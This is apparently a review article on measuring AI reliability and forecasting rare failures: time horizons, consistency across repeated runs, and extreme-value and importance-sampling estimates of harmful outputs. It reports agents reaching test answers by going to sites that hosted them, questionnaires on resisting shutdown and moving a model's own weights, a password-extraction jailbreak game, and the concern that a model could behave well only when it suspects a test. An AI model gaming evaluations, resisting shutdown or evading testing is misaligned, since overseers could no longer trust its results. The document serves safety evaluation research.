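where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s is the steepness of the decline. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, read from the same curves.

The two horizons can be far apart. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50% horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. A large lead at 50% therefore need not mean any lead at 80%. The uncertainty is far larger than the five-minute difference at 80%, so these figures don't show that the OpenAI model was more reliable.

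Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to a 99% success rate gives a task length of about seven seconds of human work. This figure is probably meaningless, because a few faulty tasks could flatten the curve enough to produce it. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% threshold does not address reliability at all and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. METR would need a much larger test to get such data, because its tasks cover many different lengths, and showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time at just one length would take about 300 independent successes without a failure.

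Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, is very critical of METR's method but notes that models' 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to their 50% horizon, though from a much lower level. Either horizon may therefore give much the same estimate of how fast agents are improving, but the choice between them matters when deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

Even the 50% horizon is uncertain for the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom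 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A high success rate on tasks that a program can grade may therefore be a poor predictor of failures on tasks that need judgement.

### Repeated attempts by agents

A time horizon is an average over tasks and attempts, so it doesn't show how consistent a model is on any one task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, one of which simulates airline customer service. Accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months of releases, but their overall reliability score, which combines consistency with other measures, had improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

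Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a success rate of 60.3% and a consistency of 0.795 on the airline tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.829 for the later GPT-5.5. If every task had the same chance of success, the expected consistency over five runs per task would be about 0.23 for GPT-5.2 and 0.48 for GPT-5.5. Both models scored much higher, so their failures were mostly concentrated on particular tasks. However, failing a task on every run also raises a model's consistency score.

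Accuracy rose by 19 points, but rule-following did not visibly improve. The share of runs without a violation, such as an incorrect refund, was 94.9% for GPT-5.2 and 93.6% for GPT-5.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The newest of the 15 models did commit fewer violations, but the test has only 26 tasks, or 130 runs per model. Even if an agent had no violations in 130 runs, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 2.3% if the runs were independent and about 11% if violations depended entirely on the task.

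Asking agents how confident they are is only a partial solution. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. An agent that succeeds on 80% of all its tasks can therefore be well calibrated by reporting 80% every time, which doesn't help a user decide which fifth of its work to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but that the models' ability to tell likely successes from likely failures had improved on the airline tasks and not on GAIA, a more open-ended test that involves searching the web.

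The GAIA results also show that an average can be too high for reasons unrelated to ability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted the test's answers. Its team has since blocked the common sites and removed other ways of reaching the answers.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. Their paper, presented at the ICLR conference, usually takes at least 30 answers to each question and divides the error into two parts:

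error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error is variance.

If a program passes a check with probability p and the result is scored by its squared distance from a pass, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. A model with a 1% chance of failing each check has an incoherence of 0.99. A model that always fails the same 1% of checks and passes the rest has the same average failure rate but an incoherence of 0. The paper uses a squared error of this kind for programming tasks and a different formula for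 multiple-choice questions.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. The longer responses were considerably more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy.

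The distinction matters for preventing failures because averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to group size. Averaging is easy with exam questions but usually impossible with actions such as deleting a file. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

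That conclusion drew strong objections. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM points out that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as extremely incoherent, and that this label doesn't indicate whether the model might pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors, responded by revising the accompanying blog post to clarify that the measure is variance's share of the error, not the amount. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the main conclusion, because they mostly compare different questions grouped by the length of the model's reasoning. The comparison of responses to the same question partly addresses this objection, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason longer when an attempt is already going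 badly.

The experiments are also a poor guide to very rare failures. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 30 answers to a question. Even if it did appear, it would barely change the total error, which consists mostly of ordinary mistakes. A model could therefore be highly incoherent on a benchmark and still behave harmfully every time a particular rare situation arises.

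Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects to what the paper measures. The calculation needs a correct answer for every question, so it compares the model with a benchmark's answers rather than with the world. Kinne is most concerned about what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model remains consistent and passes its checks while its outputs gradually move away from the truth. She argues that policymakers who relied on the paper would prepare for erratic accidents and miss this drift.

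Her objection holds for questions with no reliable answer key or an outdated one. But where the key is correct, a consistent departure from the truth would show up as bias, so the method can detect some drift. Kinne's main evidence is a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of approval. The recalls are evidence that the approval process missed problems, but not that the devices' outputs had drifted.

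## Can the worst failures be extrapolated from a small test?

A test without failures gives a developer only an upper bound on the failure rate. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it causes a failure. Two queries may both pass the test even though this chance is one in a million for the first and one in 10,000 for the second. If the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, a developer can extend the pattern to far more queries than the test contained.

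### A line through the ten highest scores

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −2.22 when p is one in 10,000 and 0.37 when p is one half. The survival probability S of a score is the share of queries that score higher. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of S follows a straight line:

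log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find a and b, the researchers rank the m test queries and give the i-th highest score a survival probability of i/(m + 1). In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as a one-in-1,001 event and the tenth highest as roughly one in 100. They fit the line by least squares to only the ten highest scores.

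Among n queries, about one should exceed the score whose survival probability is 1/n. Putting S = 1/n into the line and solving gives

score(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast of the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The same line, written in terms of p, is a power law:

−log p(n) = K × n^(1/a), with K = e^(b/a)

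Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is less than 1.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate, for example, the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. One of its main theorems concerns the highest of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, the shape must be one of three. The Gumbel distribution, which arises when a tail thins out roughly exponentially, has the survival function

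S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets its position and β its spread. For large x, the term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny. So log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, a straight line with slope −1/β.

The other two shapes arise from heavier tails and from some tails with an upper limit, and neither gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape by analogy with scaling laws. The logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, and searching through more queries for the most dangerous one also resembles optimisation. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

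### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. For simplicity, the table uses a line through these two points instead of one fitted to ten.

| Number of queries (n) | Probability that one query in n exceeds | −log p | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | −2.63 | test |
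| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 2.7 | −1.00 | forecast |

From each row to the next, −log p shrinks by a third, so the double logarithm keeps every forecast below 100%. Between the two measured rows, p rose by a factor of 100. Repeating that factor would predict 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

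The forecast depends heavily on a few test queries. If the top-0.1% value had been one in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.03%, fifty times lower. Fitting the line to ten points makes it somewhat more stable, but a different sample of test queries can still change it substantially.

A developer can also use the line in reverse to estimate how common dangerous queries are. In this example, about one query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. Jones and colleagues call the share of queries above such a threshold the behaviour frequency.

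### Forecasts about dangerous substances

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful to generate 100,000 queries for each question, all meant to extract the answer. They removed queries that already contained the answer's key word, then measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models.

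The researchers used three stand-ins for harm. The first was the probability that the model would reply with a particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate exactly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The second was the probability of the sentence's key word given the words before it, which assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. The third was the share of sampled answers that contained the key word. Scoring the exact sentence takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same instructions, while the key word may also appear in a harmless answer.

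The researchers used small sets of queries as the test and much larger sets as a stand-in for use after release. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and uses its mean and spread to calculate the highest score to expect from n draws. Their tail method uses only the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The figures in brackets give the same errors as factors.

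| Quantity forecast | Test queries | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 (about 50) | 2.4 (about 240) |
| Behaviour frequency, for thresholds from 10% to 90% | 100 to 1,000 | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk over 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1,000 | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

The tail method was clearly better on all three. As the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, its average error in worst-query risk fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal method. The log-normal forecasts of behaviour frequency got worse with more data, because extra typical queries reduced the uncertainty in the fitted curve without correcting its error in the tail.

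A typical error of a factor of 50 is still large. Across all the settings for worst-query risk, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed value. The 86% that Jones and colleagues highlight in their public summary covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. That figure is based on few cases, because there were at most 100,000 queries per substance, enough for only one such forecast for each combination of model and substance.

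The misses must also have been large. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude and the average error over all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, which would make a developer's risk estimate wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

The behaviour-frequency result is more encouraging because, for a test of m queries, the researchers made these forecasts only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold. The method could therefore estimate how common such queries were when the test was unlikely to contain one.

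Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure among many answers. They simulated the queries a model would receive in use, taking ordinary elicitation probabilities from the test and the highest ones from the line. They found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure. But they built the sets of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000, so no set contained a query more dangerous than the worst of those. The largest sets tested how small risks add up, but not whether the line holds further into the tail.

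In a smaller experiment, the researchers judged sampled answers instead of a fixed sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries 100 times, or 500 times for substances where few queries had produced a harmful answer. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5. The error was 0.47, a factor of about 3, when the forecast simply assumed that the worst test query would remain the worst. When no test query reached a 50% risk but a later one did, the forecast exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time. This figure doesn't count false alarms.

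These errors are small partly because the probabilities were large. Two probabilities between 10% and 100% can't differ by more than a factor of ten. Sampling 100 answers doesn't work for the tiny probabilities in the worked example, because a query with a one-in-10,000 chance of failure would most likely produce no failures, and its estimated score would be minus infinity. A developer would need far more samples or a more efficient technique such as importance sampling.

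### Choices between two actions

Jones and colleagues also tested a case without attackers. Businesses that use a model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "you are a health assistant", and an unlucky choice of prompt could make misbehaviour more likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields from sales to medicine. The researchers gave it these prompts and asked it 107 two-choice questions, where one answer had the model seeking power, resisting shutdown or moving its own parameters elsewhere.

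The elicitation probability was now the chance of the misaligned answer, and the forecasts were of its highest value across up to 90,000 system prompts. They were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. But these averages include questions on which at least one test prompt had already raised the chance of the misaligned answer above 50%. On the other questions, where a developer would most need a forecast, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method.

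When Jones and colleagues scored each system prompt by its combined results on ten questions, the two methods did about equally well, so the tail method's advantage was clearest when each score depended on a single question. These tests all used multiple-choice answers, and a model that picks the power-seeking option on a questionnaire may act differently when doing real work.

### Why the forecasts are usually too high

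The tail method tended to overestimate the worst-query risk for dangerous substances. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while an unbiased method would do so in about half. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used the method to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. It chose correctly 63% of the time, or 79% when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Its forecasts again tended to be too high, increasingly so at longer range.

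Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain this bias, as well as a more dangerous error in the opposite direction. They point out that the method rests on two assumptions. The logarithm of the survival probability must stay close to a straight line all the way to the number of queries in use, and the test must contain the kinds of query that will score highest in use. They break down the error in the highest score as follows:

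forecast − actual = ranking error + curvature error − missed-kind error + remainder

The ranking error comes from treating the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 event. Its true rarity varies from test to test, but averages about one in 1,780 on the line's logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest score is treated as a one-in-100 event, which is close to its average of about one in 105. Because only the highest score is far off, the line tilts upwards, and the effect grows the further the line is extended.

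Suppose the true tail in the worked example followed the line exactly. By Schwarzer and Niekum's calculations, the average forecast of the worst query in 100,000, made from a new test of 1,000, would correspond to an elicitation probability of about 6%, while the actual worst query would average about 2.5% (both averages are taken over scores). Other rules for labelling the ranks remove this bias, but forecasts would still be uncertain, even with a perfectly straight tail, because results vary randomly from one test to the next.

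The curvature error depends on the shape of the tail of the model's score distribution. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as n grows, and too low if they rise faster. The tail of normally distributed scores, for instance, bends away from the line. In theory their maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the convergence may be too slow to help at the test sizes developers can feasibly run.

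Schwarzer and Niekum found several tail shapes in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They fitted lines to samples of 5,000 conversations and forecast the highest score among 50,000. Forecasts of the longest response and the highest toxicity rating were too high on average, apparently because both scores have an upper limit and the larger samples came close to it. Forecasts of the highest total loss over a response were too low on average, and individual forecasts could miss by orders of magnitude in either direction. A developer can tell little from the ten highest test scores about which way the tail will bend beyond them.

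### A kind of failure that the test missed

A developer may delay a safe model if the forecast is too high, or release a dangerous one if it is too low. Missing a kind of query that causes failures always lowers the forecast. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query (0.9999^1000), while 100,000 queries in use will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line in the worked example would still forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7%, when the true figure is about 50%.

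Fitting a better curve would not solve this problem, because the scores of the ordinary queries may contain no information about the trick. Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. That prediction can fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements taken above it give no sign of the drop.

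The way the queries about dangerous substances were produced was unusually favourable to the method. For each substance in the main experiments, one model wrote all the queries from one instruction, and the researchers divided them into test and deployment sets without regard to content. Real users' queries vary far more, so a small sample is more likely to miss a kind that matters.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They based each prompt's score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one sample, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast for 2,050 prompts that was about 60 times too low. They picked this sample to illustrate a large error, but it shows that the method can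 fail badly over less than one order of magnitude. The forecasts could be too low because the small samples missed a kind of prompt, or because the tail is heavier than the line assumes.

### Changing the model instead of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. At each training step, they randomly divide a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its predictions are from the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

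The forecast could become more accurate because the model became more dangerous. For example, the model might fail so often on ordinary tasks that the rare ones no longer stand out. When the researchers trained on a single fixed division of the tasks, with no safeguard against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the worst failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

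Both main experiments included a rare, dangerous kind of task that the small test usually lacked. In the password game, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, has a system prompt containing a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it, and the user prompts are attempts to extract it. About one prompt in 300 contained text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model. The test sets had 44 prompts and the deployment sets had 891.

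Training for accurate forecasts cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords held out of training, so the errors themselves, measured in orders of magnitude, shrank roughly eightfold. Training directly against leaks, correcting the forecasts afterwards, or doing both cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Training for accurate forecasts and training directly against leaks each lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the better forecasts did not reduce safety.

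The score in this game covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in its answer instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, so a forecast of first-token leaks would have missed nearly half of the leaks. The trained model leaked in none, so in this case scoring only the first token did not teach it to leak later.

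The second experiment used an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps. Its risk score was its expected regret, which is how far its result falls short of the best possible one on average. About one layout in 700 had many traps. The researchers used 96 layouts to forecast the worst risk score among 1,920. Their special training cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to improve the agent's results cut it by a factor of 15. When they also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 with special training and 26 with ordinary training. In this experiment, the special training helped mainly in combination with the correction, although it also improved the agent's average result more than ordinary training did (27% against 18%).

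In both experiments, the deployment set was only about 20 times the size of the test. The method also needs scores for very large sets of tasks during training, so it would mainly help a developer who has to make many forecasts about similar tasks. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the researchers' first attempts ruined the model's ordinary replies, but a gentler version kept them normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3.

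### From thousands of queries to billions

The longest extrapolation in Jones and colleagues' experiments on worst-query risk was from 100 queries to 90,000, almost three orders of magnitude. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion needs to extrapolate over six orders of magnitude. Going from 90,000 to a billion takes another four, more than the whole distance the researchers tested, so they are too optimistic when they argue that billions of queries require only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. A kind of query that makes up one in ten million would probably be absent from all 100,000 queries for a given substance, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion.

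A larger test, of a million queries, would help. Extrapolating from it to a billion queries in use would again span three orders of magnitude, and the test would include many of the rarer kinds of query. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far into the tail, because that would require scoring about a billion queries.

Adaptive users violate the assumption that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments never learn from a reply. A real attacker who finds a query that almost works will try variations on it, so every later attempt comes from a more dangerous set of queries than the test used. The optimised prompts in the password game give some idea of the effect, though the researchers deliberately arranged for most test sets to miss them.

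In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a query with no intention of breaking the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also used extreme value theory to forecast the risk of unseen queries, and report accurate forecasts of both average and worst-case harm. Their forecasts use measured probabilities of harm, which addresses the weakness of using a fixed sentence or key word as a stand-in.

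Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a shift directly by drawing the password game's test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The squared error of the forecast for the untrained model rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to a factor of about 5,000. Training on the same mismatch reduced the error about as much as before, but it required samples of the harsher prompts. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the number of queries is large enough. A developer therefore can't rule out a dangerous shift by checking that test queries look like real ones on average.

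Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities from recent use. The forecast would then follow gradual changes in what people ask, and it would have to extrapolate less far as queries accumulated. A new kind of attack would affect the forecast only after someone had tried it. That may be soon enough for a failure the developer can correct, but too late for one that does serious harm the first time.

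## Can very rare outputs be measured directly?

Jones and colleagues' forecasts start from the elicitation probability of each test query, and their main experiments used a fixed sentence or key word as a stand-in for harm. A developer can estimate this probability by asking the model the same question many times and counting the failures, which statisticians call plain or naive Monte Carlo sampling. When failures are very rare, this method requires a very large number of answers.

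### The cost of plain sampling

If each answer fails with probability μ and the developer draws N independent answers, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is

√((1 − μ) / (N × μ))

For small μ this is almost exactly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That means about 100 million answers at a failure rate of one in a million, and 100 billion at one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) timed GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, at 0.0046 seconds per ten-token text. At that speed, 100 million texts would take a little over five days on one processor, and 100 billion would take nearly 15 years.

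A rough estimate of a failure rate μ takes far fewer answers than a precise one. Sampling about 3/μ answers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and one failure is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of ten. For a one-in-a-million failure, that means 3 million answers per query, or 3 billion for a developer checking 1,000 queries.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Sampling many answers to one prompt measures how often a model fails on that prompt. If a model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, this method would miss the failure unless the tester happened to pick one of those prompts.

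The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an early statement of the problem, concerns rare inputs. It describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never suggest a catastrophic action, and a detector that recognises such actions. Testers may search for a dangerous input and find none, so the Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding an example. One motive is that a malign system might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system could pass every test and still have a small chance of misjudging whether it is being tested, which would make catastrophe more likely than with a benign system.

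The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of a rare output from the network's structure. Suppose a detector goes off only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small for any sample to reveal. But this estimate depends almost entirely on independence, because if all 20 features had the same cause, the probability could be as high as 1%. The Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, the standard technique for rare events.

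Two contributors to that work, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, made the problem measurable in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They estimated how often a randomly drawn input makes one particular token the model's most probable next token. The model's choice is deterministic in this setting, so the output is rare only because the inputs that produce it are rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches in Wu and Hilton's paper. One favours inputs that give the target token a high score and then corrects for the bias, and the other extrapolates from the network's internal activity.

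More recent work mostly holds the input fixed and studies rare outputs. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, an automated judge rated its answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of answers also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers per request.

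### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws answers from a substitute model that fails more often, then corrects for the substitution. It rests on an identity:

μ = Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

Both sums run over every possible answer y. Here p(y) is the probability that the model under test gives that answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, and h(y) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The substitute model, usually called the proposal, gives the answer with probability q(y). The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the answer's weight. To estimate μ, the developer draws N answers from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N.

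Suppose the proposal fails on 20% of its answers, and each failure has a weight of 0.000005. In 1,000 answers there will be about 200 failures, so the estimate is 200 × 0.000005 / 1,000, or one in a million.

Yang and colleagues split the error of such an estimate into two parts:

(relative standard error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The proposal's own failure rate is r. D measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of different failures, and is zero if it has multiplied them all by the same factor. With r at 20%, an error of 10% takes 400 answers if D is zero and 1,900 if D is 3. Plain sampling of a one-in-a-million failure takes 100 million answers to reach the same error.

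Keeping D small is hard for long answers because the weight is a product over tokens. If the proposal's probability for each token is 10% too high, the weight is off by a factor of 2.6 after 10 tokens and 117 after 50.

### A precise estimate that is far too low

The main danger is a proposal that almost never produces some of the failures. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, one with a probability of 1 in 10 million and the other 9 in 10 million, for a true total of 1 in a million. The proposal produces the first kind in half of its answers and the second in only one in a million.

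A test of 1,000 answers will contain about 500 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate will then be about 1 in 10 million, which is ten times too low. The developer will have no sign that it is wrong, because the apparent standard error will be only 3% and repeating the test will probably give nearly the same number. The method is still correct on average, because about one test in 1,000 includes a failure of the second kind, whose weight of 0.9 makes that test's estimate about 900 times too high.

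A common check is the effective sample size, which falls when a few of the observed weights are much larger than the rest. In this example the observed weights are all equal, so the check would not detect a problem. Yang and colleagues stress that no such measure can guarantee that the proposal covers failures nobody has sampled. They also found that the usual score, squared relative error, can favour underestimates, because an estimate of zero scores only 1 while an estimate ten times too high scores 81. Their method did worst on an event with a probability near 1 in 10 billion, which it mostly underestimated, yet by this score that event showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling. They therefore measure error in orders of magnitude, and treat a method as adequate when 95% of repeated estimates are within a factor of ten.

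### Sampling from a modified model

Angell and colleagues use a deliberately less safe version of the tested model as their proposal. Results from 1,000 of its answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and they report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, with a greater advantage for the rarer behaviour.

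These comparisons support the method only for moderately rare failures. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 answers would contain about one failure, and that result is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which the plain sample contained no failures, where a developer most needs the method. Some published estimates are far lower than 1 in 10,000. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 in a trillion. Checking that estimate even roughly by plain sampling would take about 600 billion answers.

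Yang and colleagues solved the checking problem by choosing events whose probability they could calculate another way. In most of their tests, the event was a certain token appearing in a short text. They added up the probability the model gave that token at each position until it first appeared. Every text therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it, and about a million texts gave reference values accurate to around 1%, even for events with a probability near one in a billion.

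One proposed method uses a copy of the model, adjusted to make the event more common while staying close to the original. Tests covered 319 events in GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For ten events in 50-token texts, with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method met the factor-of-ten standard with about 1,100 samples on average, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including the training of the copies, the method used about 950 times less computing than plain sampling.

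The saving shrinks quickly as events become more common, because the amount of training required stays the same. The table gives the team's results for texts in which three chosen words had to appear in order.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples needed from the adjusted copy | Saving in samples | Saving in computing, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12-fold | 0.017-fold |
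| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113-fold | 0.42-fold |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |

Based on the team's figures, training a copy for one of these events took about as much computing as drawing 68,000 plain samples. In the first row, the method therefore used about 60 times as much computing as the plain sampling it replaced. When the three words could come in any order, the copy had to cover more ways of producing them, and the largest overall reduction in computing was 11-fold.

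This is the strongest evidence that one-in-a-billion outputs can be measured, but the team tested events whose probability they could also calculate another way. A developer who wants to know how often an agent deletes a database has no second way to calculate the answer. The team also trained each copy with a signal closely matched to its event. The errors grew when they used a copy trained for one word to estimate events that also involved other words. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small for comparable events. Larger models may therefore need more samples, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

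### Keeping the original model

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physics that does not need a proposal. It is one of the splitting methods, which copy the partial results that seem closest to the rare event. Parulekar and Liu have also applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem of rare inputs.

The method starts many answers at once and gives each an equal weight. After a few tokens it pauses, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to fail, and copies or drops answers until each group has about the same number. The copies in a group share its total weight equally. The original model then continues every answer, and the process repeats. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the answers that failed.

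For example, suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them are in a promising group. The group's total weight is 0.01. After copying, the group contains 500 answers with a weight of 0.00002 each. If five of these end in failure and no other answers do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

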